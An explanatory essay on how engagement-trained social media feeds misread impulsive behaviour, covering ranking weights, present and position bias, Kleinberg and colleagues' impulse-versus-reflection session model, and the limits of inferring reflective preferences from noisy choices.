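# Recommending What People Want on Reflection: Behavioural Biases and Noisy Choices in Algorithmic Feeds

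## How feeds learn from behaviour and which biases distort the signal

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items people see, usually by predicting how they will respond. On Facebook, Instagram and X, the result is a feed, which is a personalised ranking of posts and videos. The predictions are based on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and session length. People often click, watch and scroll in ways they would not endorse on reflection, and a system that learns from this behaviour tends to show them more of the content that prompted it. Computer scientists, economists and psychologists have therefore asked whether it is possible to infer from biased behaviour what people would want after some thought. They have also asked how a feed could serve those wants, though whether it should is a philosophical question.

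### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so ranking begins by selecting a smaller set. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a lightweight model picks out roughly 700 posts, and the system then scores about 500. On Facebook, according to Meta, the system first gathers recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages. It then reads thousands of "signals", such as how long the user tends to look at photos or how many comments a post already has. More than 100 prediction models use these signals to estimate how likely the user is to click, comment, share, keep watching and so on. The system combines the estimates into one relevance score per post and sorts by it. It then adds recommended posts from strangers, followed by advertisements.

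In its simplest form the combining step is a weighted sum. Write p for the predicted probability that this user takes a certain action on this item, and w for the weight the platform gives that action:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A feed might track only two actions, with weight 1 for a click and weight 5 for a long watch. If item A has a predicted click probability of 0.30 and a long-watch probability of 0.20, it scores 1 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.30. Item B, at 0.10 and 0.12, scores 0.70, so A ranks first. If A is a compilation of street fights, B is a cooking lesson, and the user would prefer B on reflection, the score does not include that preference. Changing the weights would not help, because A has the higher probability on both actions and so ranks first under any positive weights. B can rank first only if the platform adds a term for something other than clicking and watching.

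X published its actual weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists them as 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report to the moderators. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's developers added a comment to the code to clarify this after some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score. Each weight therefore reflects both how much the platform cares about an action and how rare the action is, so the list alone doesn't show what the platform values.

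*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the same code, counts about sixty predictions and several adjustments to their sum. For example, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep only 0.75 of their score, and repeated posts by one author lose more with each appearance. All these figures date quickly because platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed when discussing Twitter's earlier release. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes, meant to make the ranking rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

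The user then responds to the sorted feed, and the responses become training data for the next round. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. A 17-year-old in Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* saw prom posts every time she refreshed her feed that spring, though she wanted to see something else. The article does not explain how this started, but a few pauses over prom dresses could be enough, since they would bring more prom posts and more occasions to pause. Her record contains nothing about the posts the system never showed her. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls this exposure bias and points out that a missing click may mean a lack of interest or only a lack of opportunity.

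### Reading preferences off behaviour

The whole procedure assumes revealed preference, the idea that what a person chooses shows what that person wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms rely on this assumption throughout their models of users, and that it would mislead even a platform whose only aim was its users' happiness. They compare such a platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host infers that he loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

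Platforms rely on the assumption mainly because behavioural data are abundant and direct reports are scarce. Every swipe is recorded without extra effort from the user, whereas a survey question interrupts people, and many will ignore it. Meta does ask Facebook users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts people would find worthwhile, but most of the predictions it lists are about users' actions.

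Behaviour is often a good guide to what people value. Someone who watches every video on a woodworking channel to the end probably likes woodworking, and Meta reasonably treats sharing a post as a sign that the sharer valued it. Meta says it combines many predictions because no single one is a perfect gauge of value. Combining them helps when their errors run in different directions, but if clicks, watch time and replies are all biased towards the same impulsive choices, the combined score will be too.

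The signal is supposed to measure reflective preferences, which are what people want after considering their goals and how they wish to spend their time. Stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, are evidence of reflective preferences but can differ from them, for example when people answer surveys in a hurry or give the answer that makes them look good. A reflective preference doesn't have to be for improving material. A nurse coming off a night shift may decide, after thinking it over, that she wants to watch silly videos for half an hour.

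Much of the literature calls the impulsive side of a person's decisions System 1 and the reflective side System 2. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the labels "for evocativeness" and say they do not rely on the psychological connotations. In their usage, "System 1 made the choice" means the person went on to the next item without weighing whether to, and it implies nothing about the brain. Their model also assumes, rather than shows, that System 2's preferences are the person's actual ones.

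Drawing on dual-process psychology, Lerman argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike across users. A system trained for predictive accuracy would then come to favour them, even if nobody intended it. This is plausible, but she does not measure the effect, and it remains unclear how much engagement is impulsive in her sense.

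### The biases that matter in a feed

Present bias means giving extra weight to rewards available now over all later ones. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on two economic treatments of such inconsistency, by Laibson (1997) and by O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999). The standard formula is

value now = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the reward at once, u₁ the reward a day later and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which shrinks a reward a little more with each day of delay. The factor β, below 1 for a present-biased person, shrinks everything that is not immediate by the same proportion.

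Suppose a short clip is worth 7 to a viewer immediately, and a documentary is worth 10 a day later, when she finds that she understands something new. Let β, the weight she puts on any future payoff relative to an immediate one, be 0.6, with no other discounting (δ = 1). When she chooses what to watch right now, she picks the clip, because the documentary's later payoff is worth only 6 to her. She would pick the documentary if she chose a day ahead, since both payoffs would then be in the future and the clip would be worth only 4.2.

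| When she chooses | Clip | Documentary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Clip |
| In advance, for another day | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Documentary |

When viewers choose in advance, both rewards lie in the future, so β shrinks both and viewers pick the better option. When they choose on the spot, β shrinks only the documentary's reward. With these rewards, the choice reverses for any β below 0.7. With β equal to 1, viewers choose the same option in advance and in the moment.

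A feed nearly always records the choice made on the spot. If it offers this viewer the same pair every evening, her record will suggest that she prefers clips, even though she would have picked the documentary each time if she had chosen a day ahead. A "watch later" list could capture her preference for the documentary, and the platform would then have two conflicting records of her preferences.

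People can open an app out of habit, without any tempting reward. Someone at a bus stop may take out their phone and open the app because they always do so there, before considering whether they want to. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science, told the Harvard Gazette that almost everyone is prone to getting caught in a loop or a doomscroll like this. Habit differs from present bias because the person may not enjoy the session even while it lasts. In the data, though, ten sessions a day out of habit look much like ten out of keen interest.

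Inattentive users do make a choice, but they have barely looked at what they are choosing. For example, a user taps a video because the caption promises a repair trick, but the video never shows one. The feed still counts the click in the video's favour. Watch time corrects some of these cases because disappointed users leave, but a video that keeps them waiting until the last ten seconds will still score well.

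Position bias has the clearest numbers. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of a click rate that falls by more than half from the first position to the fifth, even when the items are equally relevant. It adds that a model trained on such clicks learns how the previous system ranked items instead of what the user prefers. If 30 per cent of viewers click an item at the top and fewer than 15 per cent click an equally good one in fifth position, a naive reading makes the first item seem more than twice as good, and the next ranking puts it on top again.

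In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical runs. The songs' quality, which the experimenters measured in a control condition, predicted their success poorly. The rankings were not personalised, so the effect does not depend on sophisticated prediction.

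Defaults influence which feed people use, much as position influences which posts they engage with. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X users see the algorithmic "For You" timeline when they open the app. Hours spent there are weak evidence that people prefer it to the timeline of accounts they follow, because staying takes no action.

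People are also drawn to emotional or alarming material. Lerman gives the usual evolutionary explanation that negative information gets more attention than positive because overlooking a threat could be catastrophic. Outrage makes people act, and a feed counts an angry correction as a reply, just as it counts a friendly answer. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed each user on a standard scale of 19 basic values and scored the posts in that user's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them.

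The finding fits the idea that engagement-based ranking counts anger as interest. It does not quite show that users would reject those posts on reflection, since a person can hold firm views and still want to know what the other side thinks. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein warns that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that only echo a user's tastes.

### Noise and bias

Engineers often call all of these distortions noise. *ANCHOR* (2026), which uses a language model to imitate users and generate misleading clicks, lists five kinds: misclicks, curiosity, captions, popularity and position. When the goal is to learn what people want, the term covers two different problems. Choice noise is random variation that averages out over many observations, whereas systematic bias consistently pushes choices away from people's reflective preferences and is not removed by more data of the same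 kind.

Suppose a user would, on reflection, choose a documentary over a short clip. Accidental taps are noise if they land on both equally often, and over a thousand evenings they roughly cancel. Present bias pushes the user towards the clip every evening, so more data only strengthens the platform's mistaken inference that the user prefers the clip. Any error that consistently favours one option is a bias. This includes accidental taps if autoplaying videos fill most of the screen and receive most of those taps.

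Some systematic biases are fairly easy to correct. A platform knows where it placed each item, so it can shuffle the order for a small share of users and measure how many extra clicks the top position brings. Researchers have worked on such corrections for years, and *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) develops methods for position bias and for popularity bias, the tendency of already popular items to crowd out relevant but less popular ones. A successful correction for position recovers what users would click if order had no influence, but those clicks can still be impulsive. Shuffling the list can't remove the effects of present bias and habit because they come from the user. To account for them, a platform has to change when people choose, ask them directly, or make an assumption about how impulse and reflection combine.

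## Mathematical models of a user divided between impulse and reflection

To correct for impulse, a platform has to assume something about how impulse and reflection combine. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a model simple enough to work through by hand, in which a user moves through a feed one item at a time. After each item, either impulse (System 1) moves the user straight on to the next one, or reflection (System 2) decides whether to stay. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

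### One session, item by item

Four quantities describe the user and the content:

- v, the value, is what an item is worth to System 2 on average, as long as System 2 is still interested.
- W, the outside option, is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.
- q, the span, is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still gets value from continuing.
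- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item makes System 1 continue to the next one without System 2 deciding.

System 1 reacts first. If the item does not appeal to System 1, System 2 takes over and leaves if it has had enough. If System 2 is still interested, its prospects are the same as they were at the start, because p and q never change, so continuing the session is worthwhile if starting it was.

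This splits every session into a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each of these items brings the user a net gain of v − W. Once System 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. The overrun therefore averages p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) items, and it can be zero. During the overrun the user gains nothing and gives up W with every item. Adding the two parts gives

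expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, anticipating the overrun. If the expected utility is negative, the user does not open it.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let the platform make its content gradually more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Average session (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
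| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions double in length while their value to the user falls to zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it would explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. They also prove that when only p varies, sessions are longest when the user's utility is zero, because the platform can lengthen any visit that still has value to the user by raising p.

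The platform could reach the same average session length by offering content that holds System 2's interest for longer. With p = 0 and q raised from 0.9 to 0.95, sessions also average 20 items, but their utility is 20.

A platform with a full record of session lengths could tell these two cases apart, because lengths vary more when q is 0.95 and p is 0. In other cases even a full record is useless. This follows from the two-part structure, though Kleinberg and colleagues do not spell it out. A session of three items can consist of three wanted items, two wanted and one overrun, or one wanted and two overrun. Its probability is therefore

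(1 − p)(1 − q)(q² + qp + p²)

Swapping p and q leaves this unchanged, and the same holds for sessions of any other length. So two kinds of content with p and q swapped produce the same distribution of session lengths, as long as the user visits in both cases.

With v = 6 and W = 1, content with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 gives a utility of 49, while content with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 gives a utility of 1. Both average 11 items per session. Recording more session lengths would not help the platform tell them apart, so the problem is systematic bias rather than noise. The user visits in both cases because v is high. With v = 2, a user facing p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 would foresee a loss of 7 and stay away, which the platform could at least notice. Data on who visits and who returns therefore contain information that session lengths lack.

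### Chips, salad and the choice of content

The party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison would do no harm by refilling a bowl of salad instead of chips. They acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because a restaurant knows the nutritional content of its dishes, whereas a platform rarely observes what its videos are worth to the people watching. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from a user's activity alone would also end up promoting whatever held the user's attention longest.

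A platform also cannot set p, q and v independently. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic or length, and each choice brings some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach its "content manifold". Whether longer sessions are a good sign depends on which combinations it contains.

A funny presenter, for instance, may make science videos both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. Suppose v rises steadily with p, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1, while W and q stay at 1 and 0.9. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas, utility peaks at a moreishness of about 0.68, where a session averages 12 items and is worth 14.7, compared with 10 for content with no moreishness. The longest sessions, of nearly 30 items, come at a moreishness of about 0.95 and are worth nothing. If the platform raised p in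 small steps towards that level, it would first help its users and then harm them, while session length kept rising.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if the content that produces the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for the user, then it must either be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value per item. If it is no more moreish, the overrun is no longer, so the extra session length must come from the wanted part, which means a longer span. But more wanted items with no extra overrun can leave the user worse off only if each item is worth less.

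Users can stay longer and gain less even when impulse plays no part. Someone with a dripping tap might find a set of short repair videos with v = 4 and q = 0.5. With W = 1 and p = 0, the user watches two on average and gains 6. With a padded series where v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the same person watches ten on average and gains only 5. A platform that maximises session length will pick the padded series even for a user with perfect self-control, so correcting for impulse would not change its choice.

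Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless: no content is very moreish, and all of it is worth about the same. Let a be the highest moreishness of any content on offer, and let every kind of content have an average value within b of some typical value v₀. Write L for the average session length under the content that is best for the user. Then

utility lost by maximising engagement ≤ 2bL + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

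With a = 0.1, b = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and L = 10, the loss is at most 1.23, out of a utility of roughly 10. If a is 0.9 instead, the limit rises above 19, which is more than the user's entire utility, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A library of cooking lessons might meet the conditions, but a general video feed that mixes pranks with lectures probably does not.

### What surveys, breaks and autoplay could reveal

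Since p, q and v are hidden, Kleinberg and colleagues look for extra data that would reveal them. One option is to ask people after a session how worthwhile it was and compare their answers with how long they stayed. Theorem 5.1 describes the patterns to expect.

An additional item raises utility by v − W if the user still wanted it and lowers utility by W if it belongs to the overrun. When p and q are equal, on average half of the additional items in a longer session are wanted, so longer sessions are better only if v is more than 2W. When span exceeds moreishness, very long sessions are long mostly because the user wanted to stay. Utility then rises with length, at least beyond some point, and it rises throughout if v is more than 2W. When moreishness exceeds span, very long sessions are mostly overrun, so utility eventually falls with length, and it falls from the start if v is less than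 2W.

The two kinds of content with identical session lengths show what this adds. Putting v = 6 and W = 1 into the formula in the theorem's proof gives:

| Length of session | Average utility if p = 0.5, q = 0.9 | Average utility if p = 0.9, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 5 | 5 |
| 4 items | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 items | 42.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 items | 92.5 | −6.5 |

Satisfaction that rises and then falls, as in the right-hand column, would suggest that the content is valuable but very hard to stop consuming. A few thousand answers about satisfaction could therefore provide information that a platform can't get from even a billion session lengths.

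The method needs honest answers from System 2 and sessions that share the same p, q and v. Pooling sessions from different people could mislead the platform. If enthusiasts both stay longer and give higher ratings, satisfaction will seem to rise with session length even when each person's longest sessions are their worst. Comparing sessions by the same person would reduce that problem.

Platforms could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, users want 1/(1 − q) items and overrun by p/(1 − p), where p is moreishness, so an average overrun of nine items means a moreishness of 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues advise against simply minimising the overrun, because a user who never visits has none. In the example of the funny presenter, the best feed for the user includes about two unwanted items per session.

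A platform can also test whether its content is moreish by changing the interface, for example by suggesting breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, and they prove that mixing kinds of content at random averages their parameters. Suppose one item in ten is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1, and W = 1. If the other items have p = 0.9, q = 0.9 and v = 2, the average session, counting the breaks, shrinks from 19 items to 15.4 and its utility rises from 1 to 4.6. If the other items have no moreishness, the breaks waste the user's time, and utility falls from 10 to 8.9. A sharp drop in session length after a platform introduces breaks is therefore evidence that its content was moreish. A rise in the number of users who choose to switch breaks on would also be a warning.

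Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested ways to interrupt continuous scrolling with 104 people over seven days. Their Android app detected continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes it triggered, at random, either a pop-up suggesting a break or one of two gradual interventions, which made the content harder to see or the phone vibrate more and more. The pop-up stopped people fastest. Its advantage over the gradual interventions was greatest for impulsive participants, while the type of intervention mattered less for people with high self-control.

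That fits the idea that a break helps by returning the decision to System 2. But users' ratings of the pop-up fell quickly if they did not act on it at once, whereas in the model every break gives System 2 the same chance to decide. The study also compared the interventions only with one another, not with uninterrupted scrolling, so it cannot show how much any of them benefited users.

Autoplay has the opposite effect of a break. It raises p by giving System 2 fewer chances to step in. If switching it on lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) had some of 76 American Netflix users turn the feature off, which significantly reduced their daily viewing and session length. Lead author Brennan Schaffner argues in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists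 study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that a five-second countdown gives viewers hardly any time to reconsider.

The model predicts shorter sessions without autoplay, but so does a simpler explanation, that people watch less when watching takes more effort. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need to know whether people wanted the extra viewing that came with autoplay. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

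### When the user picks from a list

Many services let people choose from several suggestions, and thumbnails can tempt them before anything plays. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to such lists. The user scans the suggestions in random order and impulsively takes the first one that appeals to System 1. System 2 chooses only if none does. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of appealing to System 1, the user chooses impulsively 67 per cent of the time with five thumbnails and 89 per cent of the time with ten.

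A longer list also gives System 2 better options when it does choose. A platform that maximises engagement usually shows more suggestions than is best for the user, but Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception. Users who fear staying longer than they want to may become choosier when the list grows, so they leave earlier and are happier.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, concentrate on which item a person picks instead of how long they stay. They give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the item's inherent value to that person, and temptation is its pull at the moment of choosing. The user takes whichever option has the highest

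choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment. The options include something outside the platform, such as going to bed or opening another app. Anwar and colleagues intend the model for services like YouTube and Netflix, where people pick what to watch. It suits X or Instagram less well, because there a user has consumed a post almost as soon as it appears.

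Suppose λ is 0.25. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 4 has a choice score of 5. Browsing another app has enrichment 2 and temptation 5, for a score of 4.25, so the user watches the documentary. Now the platform adds a prank video with enrichment 1 and temptation 9. It scores 7, so the user watches it instead, and their enrichment drops from 8 to 1. In a standard model, an extra suggestion can at most waste a moment, since the user is free to ignore it. Anwar and colleagues point out that in their model the harm has no limit, because the user will choose a sufficiently tempting item however bad it is for them.

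Recommending only enriching items fails for a different reason. One of the three authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight. To allow for this, their algorithm gives each candidate an expected enrichment:

(chance that the user picks it) × (its enrichment) + (chance that the user does not) × (enrichment of the alternative)

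The algorithm then recommends the item with the highest total. Suppose the user's alternative is doomscrolling, worth 2. An epic film with enrichment 7 and a 10 per cent chance of being picked scores 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5. A popular science show with enrichment 6 and a 60 per cent chance scores 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, so the algorithm suggests the show. If the alternative is revising for an exam, worth 8, and the chances stay the same, the film scores 7.9 and the show 6.8. The algorithm now suggests the film because the user is more likely to ignore it and go on revising. Showing nothing would score slightly higher, at 8.

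Anwar and colleagues prove that this rule, applied separately in each round, also maximises total enrichment over many rounds. The proof assumes that the platform knows every enrichment and temptation score, the weight each user gives them, and how likely each outside option is. A real platform would have to estimate all this. Their estimation method combines choices with ratings. It assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they pick one. It also requires the average enrichment of people's outside options, which they suggest collecting through short surveys.

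The first test of the algorithm used 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 warm-up rounds, users received 15 suggestions in each of 50 rounds. The algorithm produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, including when it had to estimate the scores. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives. When the platform's items were less enriching, both rankings tended to keep users on the platform. Whether a click-based feed is better than a rating-based one thus depends on what people would otherwise be doing, which clicks on the platform do not show.

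Anwar and colleagues also tested their algorithm on real data from MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record recommendations or choices, so they simulated the missing clicks from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that ratings measured pure enrichment, fitted their model to the resulting data, and then treated the fitted model as the truth for another 50 simulated rounds. Their algorithm again performed best. This shows that it does well if people behave as the model assumes and the estimated scores are right. No one in the test chose a film from the algorithm's suggestions, although they describe the result as proof that it works for "real items by real users".

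A platform could also reward its software directly for letting people leave. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender with two modules. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. The simulated users combine habits learned from past rewards with deliberate planning. Livella and colleagues call a simulated user addicted if it picks short-term rewards too often, which is not a clinical diagnosis.

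The results come from 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. With two engagement modules, users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted. Replacing one with the disengagement module reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform entirely. Slowing down the engagement module helped, and so did training both modules on every interaction, which produced more users who alternated between brief visits and healthy activities.

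Livella and colleagues modelled prolonged use as a state that tends to have harmful after-effects, so penalising it usually helps the simulated user, but a real platform can't assume that long use is harmful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a long session can come from a long span or from high moreishness, so a flat penalty would also drive away people who were glad to stay.

### Where the assumptions may fail

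Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are independent draws from one pool, so the tenth cat video is as likely to trigger System 1 as the first. They concede that in practice a click on celebrity news tends to bring more celebrity news. Experiments by the marketing researchers Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif suggest that a run of similar items makes people want more of the same, because the category comes to mind more easily and so seems more enjoyable (American Marketing Association, 2023). Woolley told Fleischman (2021) that viewers wanted to keep watching after one or two related videos, when one would expect them to have had enough.

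If that holds in feeds, a platform could change p just by grouping the same videos differently. The averaging rule for breaks would also fail, because a break in the middle of a run might do more good than one between unrelated videos.

*WatchLens* (2026), which introduces software for experiments on video recommendation, includes a small test of this kind. Thirty students used the system for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. On two of those days the suggested next videos were similar to the one just watched, and on the other two they were diverse. The students went back to the main feed more often when the suggestions were diverse, but they left the platform at about the same rate in both conditions. The sample is too small to settle whether grouping similar videos keeps people online longer.

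The constant span seems less of a worry, because Kleinberg and colleagues also solve a version in which interest fades steadily, with each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. System 2 then plans to stop after a certain number of items. Sessions still lengthen as moreishness rises, but they shorten suddenly each time System 2 decides to stop one item earlier.

The assumption that System 2 foresees its own lapses matters much more. Users do not need to know p or q, but they must be able to judge accurately what a visit will be worth to them. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 as before, and the true moreishness, p, is 0.95. An average session would last 29 items and leave the user 9 worse off. Users who foresee this stay away, but someone who believes that p is 0.8 expects to gain 6, opens the app, and loses 9 on average. If this person never learns, the platform can keep raising p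 without triggering the cold-turkey exit, and it will see no warning in session lengths or visitor numbers. In the original model the expected value of a visit is never negative, but only because users predict that value correctly.

Foresight also determines whether people can train their feeds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses how far ahead a user must look to do so. Its model contains Kleinberg and colleagues' version as a special case.

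Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, tried to simulate users with a mistaken picture of their surroundings. They hid the healthy state by setting the probability of reaching it to zero, and many more users became addicted. They conclude that imperfect knowledge makes people more dependent on social media. However, addiction also rose among simulated users who acted purely from habit and had no internal picture of their surroundings. The change may therefore have increased addiction partly by removing a healthy alternative, not only by misleading users about it.

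Finally, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session has no lasting effect on the user. They note that in economic models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person enjoys future consumption and how the person feels without it. Moreishness includes no such effect. If scrolling forms habits, p may rise gradually over months, and a two-week experiment could miss most of the harm.

Users may also resist being changed by a feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users whose opinions shift with what they consume and who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to limit the drift. A platform would read a skipped post as a lack of interest, when the user might have skipped it because it was persuasive. A feed that changes opinions can also change what System 2 values. Then v depends on what the platform has already shown, and the same session may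 be worth more or less to the user when judged by their values before the drift than by their values after it.

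## Whether reflective preferences can be recovered from noisy choices

As a platform collects more choices, the noise averages out but systematic bias remains. How much the platform can still learn about what a user wants depends on its other data and its assumptions about the bias.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

The logit rule, or softmax, is a common description of noisy choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build their model of biased choosers on it. For a user deciding between a clip and an essay, the rule is

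probability of the clip = e^(α × clip) / (e^(α × clip) + e^(α × essay))

where "clip" and "essay" stand for the utilities of the two items and α for the user's consistency. With α at 0 the user might as well toss a coin, and with a very large α the user nearly always takes the better item. Dividing this by the probability of the essay and taking the logarithm leaves

log-odds of the clip = α × (utility of the clip − utility of the essay)

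Suppose the user picks the clip 70 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The platform's estimate would have a standard error of about 0.22 after 100 evenings and about 0.02 after 10,000.

The platform still can't separate α from the utilities. A utility difference of 0.85 with α = 1 fits the record as well as a difference of 1.7 with α = 0.5, so the platform can recover the difference only up to a scale. This is harmless when ranking one person's feed, because changing the scale leaves the order of the items and the relative size of the gaps unchanged. Noise even helps a little, since a user who never slipped would reveal which item was better but not by how much.

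Now add a constant push towards the clip, b, and set α to 1:

log-odds of the clip = (utility of the clip − utility of the essay) + b

Two very different users now produce the same record:

| User | Utility difference | Bias b | Picks clip on the spot | Picks clip in advance, without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the clip | +0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Prefers the essay but gives in | −1 | 1.85 | 70% | 27% |

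A million more evenings of on-the-spot choices would let the platform estimate the sum of 0.85 almost exactly, but would leave its two parts as uncertain as before. If the bias is equally strong for all clips, it cancels when the user chooses between two of them, so the platform can still learn which clips this person likes best. The same goes for essays. But it can't learn how many of each to show, so the mix could be badly wrong even if each category is ordered perfectly.

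Choices made in advance would separate the two users, and experiments that compare choices for now with choices for later rely on this contrast. But the 27 per cent figure holds only if choosing in advance removes the bias entirely. If half the bias remains, the user who prefers the essay picks the clip 48 per cent of the time when choosing in advance. A platform that assumed no remaining bias would conclude that this user is almost indifferent between the two.

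*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) names this difficulty. An inversion problem arises when the goal concerns a mental state that behavioural data do not measure directly, so researchers must infer the state from the behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long a sound takes to return. However many pings the commander sends, turning that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity.

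In one of their examples, radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and an algorithm trained on their diagnoses will also copy the ones they made when tired. Extra data on how long each radiologist had been working would help, because fatigue changes the diagnosis without changing what is on the X-ray. An advance choice is useful for the same reason, provided it changes the bias but not the preference.

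Kleinberg et al. also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, though users said they valued these posts about as much as posts from their own group. "People You May Know", a tool that suggests new friends, showed no such pattern, and people make those choices more deliberately. The two tools also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence that automatic responses cause the bias. A laboratory experiment adds support, because time pressure, which makes choices more automatic, seemed to increase the bias.

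### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a user's behaviour does not remove the need for such assumptions, even if an observer knows exactly what the user would do in every situation.

One way to explain a person's behaviour is to combine a reward function with a planner. The reward function gives the value to the person of each action in each situation, and the planner turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits if running the planner on the reward function produces the observed behaviour.

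Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner (a model of how a person turns preferences into choices). The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs what the person does.

Consider a user who picks the essay when choosing in advance and the clip on the spot. At least five explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user decides |
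|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Acts the same way whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | Exactly what they do in each situation | Takes the most rewarding action |
| Anti-greedy | Anything except what they do | Takes the least rewarding action |
| Tempted | Essays | Pursues what they want, but slips on the spot |
| Reversed | Clips | Pursues the opposite of what they want, but slips on the spot |

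Most people would choose "tempted". "Greedy" is the extreme form of revealed preference. A greedy user never makes a mistake, so that explanation is useless for designing a feed that does better than follow users' choices.

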